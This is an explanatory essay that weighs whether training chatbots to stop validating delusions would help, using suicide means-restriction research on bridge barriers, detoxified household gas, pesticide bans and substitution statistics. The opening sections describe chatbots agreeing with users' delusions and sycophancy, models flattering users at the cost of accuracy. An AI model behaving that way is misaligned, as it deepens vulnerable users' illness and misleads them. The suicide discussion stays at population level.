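# Does restricting one source of harm help when vulnerable people could turn elsewhere? Suicide prevention evidence and chatbot validation of delusions

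## The claim that people would only turn elsewhere

Some chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language, have agreed with users who were losing touch with reality. A user writes that the neighbours are sending coded signals with their porch light, and the program answers that the pattern does look deliberate. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, are among the psychologists who want developers to change this, so that a chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, offers another explanation and does not endorse the belief. One objection is that the change would be pointless, because the same people would find agreement somewhere else. Suicide prevention has met an objection of the same shape for decades, whenever someone proposed a barrier on a bridge or some other way of blocking a method, and in that field researchers have been able to test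 it. (Readers who are in crisis, or worried about someone who is, can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line or emergency number elsewhere.)

The strongest form of the objection is that someone inclined to delusion who meets disagreement from one chatbot can open a rival product within a minute. If every commercial chatbot disagrees, they can turn to forums where strangers share the belief. If the forums close, there is still television, where patients have found messages they believed were meant for them, even though television doesn't respond to its viewers. Carlbring and Andersson point out that patients in different decades have found such messages in radio, in television and on online platforms.

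Delusions about technology are older than broadcasting. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, cite James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. John Haslam described his case in 1810. *AI in Psychotherapy* notes that some people build such beliefs around satellites or implants without ever using the technology. If people can form these delusions around a machine that doesn't exist, the way a chatbot responds can hardly matter.

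The objection is right that delusions take their subject matter from whatever surrounds the patient. Nielsen and Osler apply an older phrase, "old wine in new bottles", to the latest ones. But the history shows only that people find material for their delusions. It doesn't show whether people became more ill with some kinds of material than with others, and the objection depends on that comparison.

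### The same belief about a bridge

The older version of this claim is that a person stopped at a bridge will die by suicide another way. In *Belief in the Inevitability of Suicide*, Miller, Azrael and Hemenway (2006) measured how many Americans believe it. More than 1,000 people had by then jumped to their deaths from San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, which had no barrier at the time but now has a net. The researchers asked a national sample of 2,770 people what difference a barrier would have made to those who died. Interviewers dialled telephone numbers at random, according to *Suicide*, the Harvard Injury Control Research Center's summary of its own studies.

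Thirty-four per cent of respondents thought that every jumper would have found another way to die, and a further 40% thought that most would have. So about three in four expected a barrier to save a minority at best. Gun ownership and cigarette smoking were the strongest predictors of the belief that it would have saved nobody. This may be because gun owners and smokers both use a product that public health officials would like to restrict, but that is only a guess. Miller and colleagues worried that voters and officials who hold the belief may block prevention measures that would work.

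In a later survey, run in the summer of 2019, Conner, Azrael and Miller questioned adults who live in homes with guns (*Perceptions of Firearm Accessibility and Suicide Among US Adults*, 2022). They told respondents that about 2,000 people in the United States die by firearm suicide each month and asked how many in every hundred would have found another way to kill themselves without access to a gun. Of the 3,925 who answered, 36% said all of them. The figure was 41% among gun owners and 25% among people who lived with a gun but didn't own one. Roughly half of each group gave a lower number that was still above 50. Clinicians are somewhat less fatalistic. In an earlier study of emergency department staff, cited by Conner and colleagues, 46% thought that most such people would have died by other means and 9% thought that restriction would have saved no one.

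The similar results, 34% in one survey and 36% in the other, are not good evidence that opinion has stayed the same, because the earlier sample was national and the later one covered only households with guns. Both surveys also record what people believe about an event that never happened. In the 2019 question, "found another way to kill themselves" covers both trying again and dying, yet the Harvard Injury Control Research Center reports that the share of attempts that end in death differs widely between methods. A respondent might reasonably think that everyone would try another method and that many would survive, but the question did not allow for that answer.

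### Terms

*Means restriction* is making a method of suicide harder to reach or less deadly for a whole population, for example by putting a barrier on a bridge. *Substitution* is when people respond by moving to another method. Suppose a barrier prevents ten deaths a year at a bridge. Substitution is partial if four additional people die by other methods each year, and complete if ten do, because the barrier then hasn't reduced total deaths. The review *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods* (2010) treats substitution as a potential problem for the whole approach, and concludes that restriction can be effective where substitution is less likely.

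In the narrower case of *site displacement*, the person uses the same method at a different place. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* looked for a rise in deaths at other bridges and high places in the Australian state of Victoria after engineers put a barrier on the West Gate Bridge, and found none.

The term "substitution" also applies easily to chatbots, where the restriction is on agreeing with a delusion. A user who moves to a competitor or a forum because a chatbot has begun to disagree is substituting one source of agreement for another.

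A *delusion* is a false belief that someone holds with strong conviction despite clear evidence against it, such as the certainty that one's neighbours are spies. The DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, similarly defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Nielsen and Osler accept this definition only as a rough guide. It does not cleanly separate delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiratorial thinking, and a belief can be a delusion without having the textbook features. This is a problem for anyone training a chatbot not to endorse delusions, because the chatbot has to distinguish them from beliefs that are merely odd.

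*Validation* of a delusion is a reply that treats the belief as true or builds on it, such as telling the man with the porch-light theory that he should write down the sequence of flashes. Telling him that it sounds frightening to feel watched in his own home is sympathy, and makes no claim about the neighbours. Clinicians sometimes call this sympathetic reply "validating" too, but they mean that it validates the emotion. Carlbring and Andersson recommend this kind of reply while warning against validating the belief.

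Many such replies reflect *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. For example, a user announces a breakthrough in physics, and the model congratulates them instead of pointing out the mistake. Nielsen and Osler attribute this tendency to training, in which developers steer models towards answers that users rate well. Most users get bad advice or unearned praise as a result, but a deluded user gets validation of the delusion.

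### What the claim needs

"They would only turn elsewhere" sounds like a single prediction. It contains three:

1. Most of the people whom the restriction blocks move to another source.
2. The new source harms them as much as the old one would have.
3. They move soon enough for that harm to follow.

If any one of the three predictions is false, the restriction still does some good, even when the other two are true. Suppose that one chatbot's agreement with delusions would have seriously harmed 100 people over a year, and that its developer trains it to stop agreeing. If only 20 of the 100 look for another source, the other 80 avoid the harm. If all 100 turn to forums where some members argue back and the damage is half as great, half the harm is avoided. If all 100 find something just as bad but take months to do it, some will have entered treatment or come through the episode by then, and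 will be better able to resist the new source.

A substitute that is far worse than the original can cancel the gain even when few people move to it. If 20 out of 100 people switch to something five times as harmful, the total harm is unchanged. This is a different argument, that restriction backfires, and it needs evidence that the substitute is that much worse. A more modest objection is that substitution removes much of the benefit, which may well be true of many restrictions that are still worth having.

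The suicide literature suggests that some of the three predictions can be true while others are false. *Suicide Prevention Through Means Restriction*, Daigle's critical review of earlier studies, found that many people prefer one particular method, which limits how many would switch to another. Suicidal crises are very often short, so a person who meets an obstacle may not return to the plan. Where people did switch methods, the shift appeared to be partial and to happen over a longer period.

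On timing, the objection that people would turn elsewhere is probably stronger for chatbots than for bridges, because delusions often outlast suicidal crises and so give a person more time to find a new source. Even this is uncertain, because Nielsen and Osler raise the possibility that many of the reported cases belong to an acute type of psychosis that clears within weeks or even days.

If people turn elsewhere, the harm depends heavily on what they turn to. Halassa, in *AI Psychosis?*, compares chatbots with the private journals and online forums in which people used to elaborate strange theories. A journal only records ideas, and a forum sometimes pushes back, whereas a chatbot will take up any line of thought and develop it. A news report excerpted on Slashdot similarly compares chatbots with YouTube and the local library, where people once looked for material, and describes chatbots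 as giving the same reinforcement in a "much faster, more concentrated dose". If that is right, the older sources are weak substitutes for a sycophantic chatbot, though another such chatbot would be a strong one.

### Who makes the claim

Nobody prominent seems to have argued explicitly that chatbots may as well keep validating delusions because the people who hold them would find validation elsewhere. Two related claims have public defenders.

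One version of this claim comes from the debate over whether to keep minors away from chatbots. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would bar anyone under eighteen from using "companion" chatbots. The Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* argues that the bill would backfire because only responsible American companies would comply, which would leave teenagers with foreign services, unmoderated open-source models and short-lived platforms that are more dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media* makes a milder argument about school districts that ban AI assistants. It argues that a prohibition "does not remove the demand" and will probably move it somewhere less visible. Both articles concern the loss of a whole product. A user who still has the chatbot but can no longer get it to agree with a delusion has lost much less, and may have less reason to leave.

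The other claim is that the patients would have become ill anyway. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made this claim on the *All-In* podcast in August 2025. Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder's 'AI Psychosis'* quotes him calling the idea of AI psychosis a moral panic "updated for AI". Business Insider's *White House AI czar David Sacks says 'AI psychosis' is similar to the 'moral panic' of social media's early days* (2025) reports that he cited a psychiatrist who doubted that chatbots bring on psychosis in people with no other risk factors, and concluded that it was "just a manifestation or outlet for pre-existing problems". That conclusion does not follow, because something harmless to people without a vulnerability can still do real damage to people who have one. Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who described a dozen such patients, makes this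 point in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse* by comparison with cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer but do not give it to every smoker.

The columnist John Mac Ghlionn comes closest to the full claim, in The American Spectator's *A New Psychosis Consuming America*. Mac Ghlionn writes that people with psychosis have always seized on whatever was available, and that replacing ChatGPT with cult documents or political pamphlets would lead to the same sleepless nights and sprawling theories. In Mac Ghlionn's words, "The props change. The illness does not." But Mac Ghlionn also grants that chatbots can magnify existing struggles, and calls them "accelerants, not instigators". These positions are hard to reconcile unless pamphlets speed up the illness as much as chatbots do, and Mac Ghlionn offers no evidence that they do.

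Academic sceptics are more careful. Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, then, with so many users, clinics should be seeing far more cases. A study of 215,712 patients' records, summarised in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), did find such cases to be rare, though they were most common among people in a first episode of psychosis. But Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes four roles a chatbot might play, and the argument from low numbers bears on only one of them, the catalyst, which triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. That role is very hard to prove, according to the interview. A chatbot that never acted as a catalyst could still be an amplifier, which worsens symptoms in someone who has such a history.

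The claim that these people would have fallen ill regardless also conflicts with the claim that they would turn elsewhere, although the two are often made together. The argument that restriction is useless because people would find agreement from another source assumes that agreement harms them. If they would have fallen ill regardless, it makes no difference which source they turn to.

In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers the informal term "AI-associated psychosis" for psychosis that begins or worsens in connection with chatbot use, because it leaves the cause open. Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a great many showers at the start of a manic episode, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. If heavy chatbot use is a symptom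 in the same way, retraining chatbots would do little to help. Or perhaps these patients "would have had an episode regardless", and the chatbot made it worse or brought it on sooner. In that case, even people who were certain to fall ill could still benefit from a chatbot that doesn't agree with their delusions.

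## How substitution is calculated, and why it is hard to measure

Two of the predictions behind "they would only turn elsewhere" come down to numbers. The *switching share* (s) is the fraction of people blocked at one source who turn to another. The *relative harm* (r) is the harm per person at the substitute divided by the harm per person at the original source. Together they determine how much good a restriction does:

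share of harm prevented = 1 − s × r

For suicide methods, the harm per person is the *case fatality*, the share of attempts by a given method that end in death. In an invented example, 100 people would have used method A, which has a case fatality of 0.7, so 70 would have died. After a restriction puts method A out of reach, 60 of them make no attempt and 40 use method B, which has a case fatality of 0.2, so 8 die. Here s is 0.4 and r is 0.2 ÷ 0.7 (about 0.29). Their product, 0.11, is the 8 deaths by method B as a share of the original 70. The restriction prevents the other 62 deaths, or 89%.

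So substitution in this example is 40% if we count attempts and 11% if we count deaths. Both figures are correct, but seeing only one could mislead a reader. In *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues (2011) also point out that restricting a highly lethal method means more people survive, even when some of them switch to another method.

Restriction can also increase deaths. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people switch to a method with a case fatality of 0.9. Then 72 die, two more than without the restriction. The break-even point is s × r = 1, which here means about 78 people switching. If the substitute is no more harmful than the original, r is at most 1, and since s can't exceed 1 either, the restriction can't increase the total harm.

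Substitution most easily cancels the benefit of restriction when the restricted method seldom kills. If 2 in 100 attempts by the restricted method are fatal and 20 in 100 by the substitute are, r is 10, and the benefit is gone once a tenth of people switch. Harvard School of Public Health's *Means Reduction Saves Lives*, a page that otherwise argues for means restriction, warns that restricting a method of low lethality does not always reduce the overall suicide rate.

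The formula also applies to harms other than suicide. For a chatbot that stops validating delusions, "harm per person" might be hospital admissions or weeks of psychosis, and the break-even point would be the same.

### Putting real numbers in

Whitmer and Woods (2013), in *Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier*, estimated how many lives a barrier would save at the Golden Gate Bridge, which did not yet have a net. They assumed the worst case, in which everyone the barrier stopped would attempt suicide some other way (s = 1). Without a barrier, they expected 588 deaths at the bridge over 20 years. If all of those people switched methods and died at the same rate as other people who attempted suicide in San Francisco, about 260 would die and 328 would survive, so r is about 0.44. Some survivors would die in later attempts, so Whitmer and Woods applied rates of 12% to 13% from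 long-term Swedish and Finnish studies and estimated that the barrier would save about 286 lives, nearly half of the 588.

I would not lean on the exact figure, because r is uncertain in both directions.

Whitmer and Woods calculated case fatality by comparing deaths with hospital admissions, which leaves out survivors who never reached a hospital, so the true r may be lower. But people who travel to a famous bridge may be more determined than the average person who attempts suicide, and more likely to die whatever they do next. Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, list intent, along with the lethality of the two methods, as a factor in how much substitution matters. A method's average case fatality describes the people who already use it, and those who switch to it may differ.

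Researchers often assume a value for s because they have no way to measure it. In *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions*, Ryen and Vimefall (2025) found 16 economic evaluations, only three of which quantified the effect of a means restriction. Whitmer and Woods assumed that everyone would switch, another team assumed a small amount of substitution, and a third assumed none. Ryen and Vimefall add that substitution can also be delayed, as when someone who is stopped today makes an attempt years later. The value of s therefore depends on the period researchers consider, which ranged from one to a hundred years in the evaluations reviewed.

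### Why totals mislead

A death register shows how someone died, but not whether they had first gone to a bridge and found a barrier there, so it can give only the product s × r, not s and r separately. If deaths by the restricted method fall by 70 and deaths by all other methods rise by 8, then s × r is 8 ÷ 70. This assumes that deaths by other methods would otherwise have stayed level, which is rarely true.

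In *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared suicides in South Korea during the 95 months before the country began to ban its most toxic pesticides, in late 2011, with those in the 145 months that followed. Suicides by pesticide fell from an average of 244 a month to 81, a drop of 163, while suicides by all other methods rose by 164 a month. The average for all methods combined was 1,120 a month before and 1,121 after. On these totals, substitution looks almost exactly complete.

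Kim and colleagues reject that reading, partly because deaths by one of the other methods had begun to climb in August 2008, more than three years before the ban. Their figures for this rise are hard to reconcile. They report that the monthly average rose from 33 to 141, yet they count only 3,300 such deaths in the whole period before the ban, and 40 months at 141 would come to 5,640. Perhaps the higher average includes months after the ban, which would make it weaker evidence of an earlier rise. Another analysis they cite also dates the start of the rise to 2008. Their better argument is that the people who died by the two methods differed in age. Of those who died by pesticide, 55% were 65 or older, compared with 7% of those who died by the method that was rising. If older farmers had been switching to that method in large numbers, the second figure should have been much higher.

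Chance can hide a restriction's effect even when suicide rates have no underlying trend. Suppose a region has 600 suicides a year and one method accounts for 4% of them, or 24 deaths. A restriction could prevent all 24 with no substitution, and the drop might still be invisible in the total. Such counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the expected count, so the standard deviation of the yearly total is the square root of 600, or about 24. Chance alone would move the total by more than that in roughly one year out of three. Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution implies, according to *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016).

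*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the absence of those 24 deaths from the total, at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 16 years of data before the restriction and another 16 after it. If suicides by other methods replaced half of those deaths, researchers would need more than 60 years of data on each side, and no region's suicide rate stays otherwise constant for that long.

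*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which pooled studies of barriers and similar measures, illustrates this limit. Deaths at the protected sites fell by 91%, but the rate of all suicides afterwards was 0.97 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.83 to 1.14. The method accounts for perhaps 5% of suicides, so eliminating it with no substitution would give a ratio of about 0.95, and complete substitution would give 1. Both values are well inside the interval, so the overall rate can't show which is closer to the truth.

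Low statistical power also weakens the case against substitution. Researchers who find no statistically significant rise in deaths by other methods often report no evidence of substitution. In a small study, that result would be likely even if additional deaths by other methods had offset half the reduction in deaths by the restricted method.

Substitution would be even harder to measure with chatbots. The study of patients' records described earlier found few cases connected with chatbots, so if one developer stopped its model from validating delusions, national figures for psychosis would barely change, whether or not the restriction helped. Researchers would have to count the cases in which a chatbot played a part, then look for the people who had turned elsewhere.

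### Projecting the earlier trend

Researchers usually account for background trends with an *interrupted time series*. They collect regular counts over several years, fit a line to the counts from before the restriction, and extend it to estimate what would have happened without the restriction. They then compare the actual counts with the line. If deaths by other methods had been rising by 10 a year for a decade and kept rising at that rate after the restriction, a simple before-and-after comparison would show an increase, but an interrupted time series would show no effect.

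Lopez Bernal and colleagues give the standard model:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Y is the count, T is the time since the study began, and X is 0 before the restriction and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the earlier trend. β₂ is a sudden change in level, such as a barrier might cause by closing a site overnight, and β₃ is a change in slope. In Lopez Bernal and colleagues' worked example, hospital admissions for acute coronary events dropped to about 11% below the projected level after Italy banned smoking in public places in January 2005. They advise researchers to decide before looking at the results whether they expect a sudden or a gradual change, because someone who tries several shapes and keeps the one that fits best can easily mistake chance for an effect.

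In South Korea, Kim and colleagues expected a gradual change, because farms and shops would still have old stock, and they found one. Pesticide suicides were already declining before the ban, so the raw fall of 67% overstates the ban's effect. Compared with the projected trend, the reduction was 48%, or about 10,800 deaths prevented over 12 years. The interval around that estimate is very wide, from 567 extra deaths to 29,715 prevented. This is to be expected, because the effect of any error in the trend's slope grows over 12 years. A second version of the model, fitted only to the years before the ban, gave a similar estimate with an interval whose lower end was just above zero. Kim and colleagues also applied the method to all suicides and found that these had turned downwards relative to their earlier trend, although the averages before and after the ban were almost the same.

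A projected line can't separate the effect of a restriction from the effects of anything else that happened at about the same time. South Korea, for example, passed a suicide prevention law in March 2011, only months before the ban. One remedy is to also follow a comparable place that had no restriction. *Assessing the Efficacy of Restricting Access to Barbecue Charcoal for Suicide Prevention* reports a trial in Taiwan in which the suicide rate by the restricted method fell by 37% in New Taipei City, which had the restriction, but also by about 29% in Taipei City and 11% in Kaohsiung, the two controls. Without the controls, researchers would have credited the restriction with a decline that was partly under way already.

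### A regression over 29 restrictions

Perhaps the most ambitious attempt to measure substitution across countries is *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, by Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021). They searched five databases and found 62 studies, from 26 countries, of national restrictions on pesticides, household gas, vehicle exhaust and medicines. For 29 of the studies, they could compare the suicide rate in the year before the restriction with the rate five years afterwards for pesticides and medicines, or ten years afterwards for gases. They allowed longer for gases because old cars and gas supplies take a long time to replace.

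Deaths by the restricted poison fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, while deaths by all other methods barely changed (a median of −0.09). If substitution had been complete, and deaths by other methods had otherwise stayed level, they should have risen by about as much as the poison deaths fell. But the change in deaths by other methods varied greatly between restrictions. The middle half of the results ranged from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65, a spread more than twice as wide as for the restricted poisons.

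Lim and colleagues then plotted the two changes against each other and fitted a line. A slope of −1 would mean that every fall in deaths by the poison came with an equal rise in deaths by other methods. They found a slope of −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and concluded that the changes in other methods were coincidental. Taken at face value, the interval excludes complete substitution by a wide margin, but it is consistent with a rise in deaths by other methods that offset up to a quarter of the fall.

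This result is much weaker than it looks because of the choice of axes. According to the caption, the horizontal axis shows the change in other methods and the vertical axis shows the change in the restricted poison. A regression line gets flatter when the horizontal variable has a lot of unrelated variation, and deaths by other methods vary for many reasons. With these axes, complete substitution everywhere would have given a slope of only about −0.25, which is at the very end of the published interval.

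The published figures are enough to reverse the regression, so that it shows how suicides by other methods changed for each unit of change in suicides by the restricted poison. The slope is then about −0.23, with an interval from roughly −1.0 to 0.55. On this reading, the best single estimate is that suicides by other methods offset a little under a quarter of the fall in suicides by the restricted poison. The data barely exclude complete substitution, if at all, and are also compatible with no substitution.

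The underlying comparisons have weaknesses, most of which Lim and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing a single year before a restriction with a single year after it gives a noisy measure that doesn't account for earlier trends or other policies introduced at the same time. The "before" year can also be unreliable. Before one painkiller was withdrawn, for example, health authorities had already encouraged doctors to prescribe alternatives. Only four of the 62 studies used an interrupted time series, and all four concerned painkillers in England and Wales. Only nine of the studies came from low- and middle-income countries, where 77% of suicides occur, and none came from Africa or South America.

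The rises in other methods also formed a pattern, tending to follow changes to household gas between 1960 and 1975. Lim and colleagues attribute them to conditions at the time, when more people were acquiring cars and toxic sedatives. That may be right, but a growing supply of alternatives would also make it easier for people to switch, so the explanation is as consistent with substitution as with coincidence.

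### How good the reviews are

Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, looked at the same gas and exhaust evidence and concluded that there had been some substitution. Their paper is an umbrella review, a systematic review of systematic reviews. They screened about 4,500 titles and included 20 reviews, which covered 179 separate studies from 32 countries. Fourteen of the 20 reviews had checked whether people switched to other sites or methods, and their findings depended on the kind of restriction.

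Steeg and colleagues graded each review with AMSTAR-2, a standard checklist for how well a review is carried out and documented. Twelve of the 20 received the lowest grade, "critically low", which means they failed two or more of the items the checklist treats as critical. The usual failures were not registering a plan in advance and not listing the excluded studies with reasons. Both make it easier for a team to pick studies that suit its conclusion, perhaps without meaning to. Three reviews received the highest grade, and one of those, on suicide on roads, found no eligible studies.

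A review with a critically low grade may still have reached the right answer. Four of the twelve came out before the main public register for such plans opened in 2011 or in the two years after, when few teams registered anything. Steeg and colleagues also graded only the reviews, not the 179 individual studies. Lim and colleagues' review received a grade of moderate to high, and Steeg and colleagues do not list the direction of its regression as a weakness.

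Agreement between reviews can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Ten of the 20 reviews covered jumping, and together they drew on only 22 studies. Their overlap was 35% on the measure Steeg and colleagues used, where anything above 15% counts as very high, so their agreement about bridge barriers rests mostly on the same few studies. For medicines and firearms, the overlap was 4%.

In *Means Restriction for Suicide Prevention*, a smaller umbrella review, Nevarez-Flores, Pandey and colleagues (2024) covered 12 reviews, most of which judged means restriction successful. They say that how common a method is and whether people substitute another both affect whether restricting it works. How common the method is also affects whether researchers can measure the result. Household gas accounted for about two in five suicides in England and Wales in the early 1960s, and yearly variation is far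 too small to hide the loss of a method that common.

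## Making a common method less deadly: household gas and pesticides

In 1960 British households cooked and heated with coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Over the next fifteen years or so, the gas industry reduced the carbon monoxide and then moved to natural gas, which contains virtually none. People went on using their cookers, but the share of suicides in England and Wales involving household gas fell from about two in five to hardly any.

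Making household gas or a pesticide less poisonous restricts a method of suicide without putting it out of reach. The benefit of a bridge barrier depends on whether people give up, wait or go elsewhere, but someone who attempts suicide with a less poisonous gas or pesticide may survive without doing anything differently. The formula 1 − s × r covers this case too, if the safer version counts as the substitute. Suppose a method used to kill half of the people who attempted suicide with it, now kills one in twenty, and is still used by everyone who would have used it before. Then s is 1 and r is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1, so the restriction prevents 90% of the deaths.

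A chatbot that stops agreeing with delusions is more like the new gas than like a bridge barrier, because the user keeps the product and loses only the harmful part. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot user may notice the disagreement in the first reply, whereas householders couldn't easily tell how much carbon monoxide was in their gas and so had little reason to look for something else.

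### Who switched in Britain

The best-known account is Kreitman's *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (1976). Kreitman found that in both England and Wales and Scotland, suicides by gas fell in every age group of both sexes as the carbon monoxide content of household gas fell. Kreitman also examined a change in the international classification of causes of death, the figures for accidental deaths, and the use of gas in attempts that people survived, and concluded that a simple causal explanation was likely. Kreitman thought that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced such a change.

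Kreitman wrote that suicide by other methods "has in general increased, markedly so in some groups", and that in certain groups this rise seemed to offset the fall in gas deaths. Total suicides fell because the overall rise in other methods was smaller than the drop in gas deaths. Later writers have nevertheless cited the paper as evidence that people did not switch. For example, Lin and Lu (2011), in *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan*, describe it as showing that the total fell because other methods did not rise to compensate.

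Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, re-examined suicides in England and Wales from 1950 to 1975 by age, sex and method. Gas suicides fell steeply among men and women of all ages. Among women and younger men, a rise in fatal drug overdoses offset part of this fall. Overdose deaths rose only modestly among older men, so most of the benefit remained for them. Suicides by other methods did not increase straight away.

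Overdoses may have risen partly because some people who would have used gas turned to medicines. But toxic sedatives were also becoming more common, as Lim and colleagues noted, so overdose deaths might have risen anyway. Doctors later replaced these drugs with much less toxic ones, which made overdose a less deadly substitute for gas.

### The same change in ten places

A crude measure of substitution is the rise in deaths by other methods divided by the fall in deaths by the restricted one. Lim and colleagues collected national figures that allow this calculation for household gas in ten places. In England and Wales, gas suicides fell from 10.4 per 100,000 people in 1962–63 to 1.75 in 1970–71, a drop of 8.65. The overall suicide rate fell from 24.15 to 16.15, a drop of 8.00. Suicides by other methods must therefore have risen by 0.65, about 8% of the fall in gas deaths.

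(These levels are roughly twice the true suicide rate for England and Wales, possibly because someone added the rates for men and women together. The percentage is still about right as long as the error affects all four figures equally.)

The table gives the same calculation for the other places, with rates per 100,000 people, starting with those where gas accounted for the largest share of suicides.

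| Place and period | Gas as a share of all suicides at the start | Change in gas suicides | Change in other suicides | Crude substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1962–1975 | 46% | −4.00 | +3.06 | 76% |
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | −8.65 | +0.65 | 8% |
| Northern Ireland, 1964–1988 | 38% | −2.06 | +6.33 | 307% |
| Netherlands, 1962–1973 | 21% | −1.36 | +3.42 | 251% |
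| Switzerland, 1954–1965 | 16% | −1.88 | −2.17 | none |
| Australia, 1960–1970 | 13% | −0.78 | +2.45 | 314% |
| West Germany, 1963–1976 | 12% | −2.17 | +4.47 | 206% |
| Japan, 1969–1982 | 8% | −0.47 | +3.43 | 730% |
| United States, 1950–1970 | 6% | −0.71 | +0.90 | 127% |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 4% | −0.61 | +5.93 | 972% |

Switching to other methods can't plausibly explain the Dutch figures, although someone could quote them to show that restriction backfires, just as someone could quote England and Wales to show that it works. Other suicides in the Netherlands rose by two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched, the alternatives would have had to be two and a half times as deadly to produce that rise, which is impossible if gas killed more than 40% of the people who used it. If the alternatives were only as deadly as gas,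 switching could account for at most 1.36 of the 3.42 additional deaths. Something else must have caused the other 60%, and it could have caused the remaining 40% as well.

The most extreme percentages come from places where few people had used gas. In Belgium, gas accounted for only 4% of suicides, so almost any national trend in suicides by other methods would be far larger than the number of people who could have switched from gas. The Swiss figures are misleading in the opposite direction, because other suicides fell by more than gas suicides did, and it would be odd to credit safer gas with that decline.

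The 8% for England and Wales also calls for caution, because a background trend could be hiding some switching there. The figure also depends heavily on the years compared. In Lim and colleagues' ten-year comparison, gas suicides in England and Wales fell by 93% and other suicides rose by 28%. With the same starting levels as before, gas suicides would fall by about 9.7 and other suicides would rise by about 3.9, making crude substitution 40% instead of 8%. Over a longer period, people have more time to discover that gas no longer kills and to switch, but cars and prescription drugs also have more time to spread. The totals can't separate these two effects.

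Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, compared countries to try to separate switching between methods from coincidental rises in other suicides. Some criminologists had cited the British experience as evidence that removing opportunities prevents crime, and the smaller effects in Scotland and the Netherlands seemed to weaken that argument. Clarke and Mayhew treated a rise in poisoning by solids or liquids as a sign that people who would otherwise have used gas were switching, and a general rise in all other methods as a coincidence. They concluded that safer gas had prevented suicides in both Scotland and the Netherlands, but that an unrelated rise in other suicides had hidden the effect.

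Their evidence did not rule out switching, and the test depends on a guess about what people would switch to. If some people had switched from gas to a violent method, the test would not have detected it. By the same test, the rise in overdoses among women and younger men in England and Wales looks like switching.

### Unemployment as another explanation

Between 1962 and 1971, unemployment in the United Kingdom rose while suicide fell, the reverse of the earlier pattern in Britain and of the pattern in other developed countries at the time. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, proposed that safer gas explained this "British anomaly". Suicide by other methods rose with unemployment, with a correlation of 0.88 between 1955 and 1980 and 0.70 between 1964 and 1974.

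If unemployment was driving up suicides by other methods, many of the additional deaths would have happened even if household gas had stayed toxic. Substitution in Britain would then be lower than it appears from the crude figures, and safer gas would have saved more lives than the fall in total suicides.

The correlations support this only weakly. Two series that both climb over 25 years will usually correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The shorter period is only 11 years, and a correlation of 0.70 from 11 independent yearly figures has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. Unemployment also rose while the gas was changing, so deaths among people who switched from gas to other methods would also have correlated with unemployment. Kreitman and Platt thought the relationship between unemployment and suicide was complex and probably largely indirect.

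### Slower and partial versions

When a gas company changed its supply, it changed the gas in every home on the network. Few restrictions have such complete *coverage*, the share of the available supply of a harm that a restriction reaches. Coverage grew more slowly for car exhaust, which contains the same poison, carbon monoxide. Catalytic converters remove most of it, but governments required them only in new cars, and older cars stayed on the road for years.

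In England and Wales, where the catalytic converter requirement began in 1993, exhaust suicides fell from 2.54 per 100,000 in 1992 to 1.06 in 1998. Other suicides rose by 0.62 per 100,000, equal to 42% of that fall, which is a crude measure of substitution. In Australia, the exhaust suicide rate was 36% higher about ten years after the requirement than before it. Japan's 1975 standards removed only part of the carbon monoxide, and exhaust suicides roughly doubled by 1981 as more people bought cars. Lim and colleagues attribute the contrast with household gas to how widely and how quickly each change took effect.

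Limiting the size of medicine packs is a milder restriction still. The tablets are as toxic as before, but a household is likely to have fewer of them when a crisis comes. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, after the United Kingdom limited packs of common painkillers in 1998, suicides by the main one fell by 40% in England and Wales, and suicides by other methods hardly changed. Australia limited prescriptions of barbiturates, a group of sedatives, from 1967. Within four years, drug suicides fell by 2.79 per 100,000 and all suicides by 2.81, so the rate for other methods barely changed.

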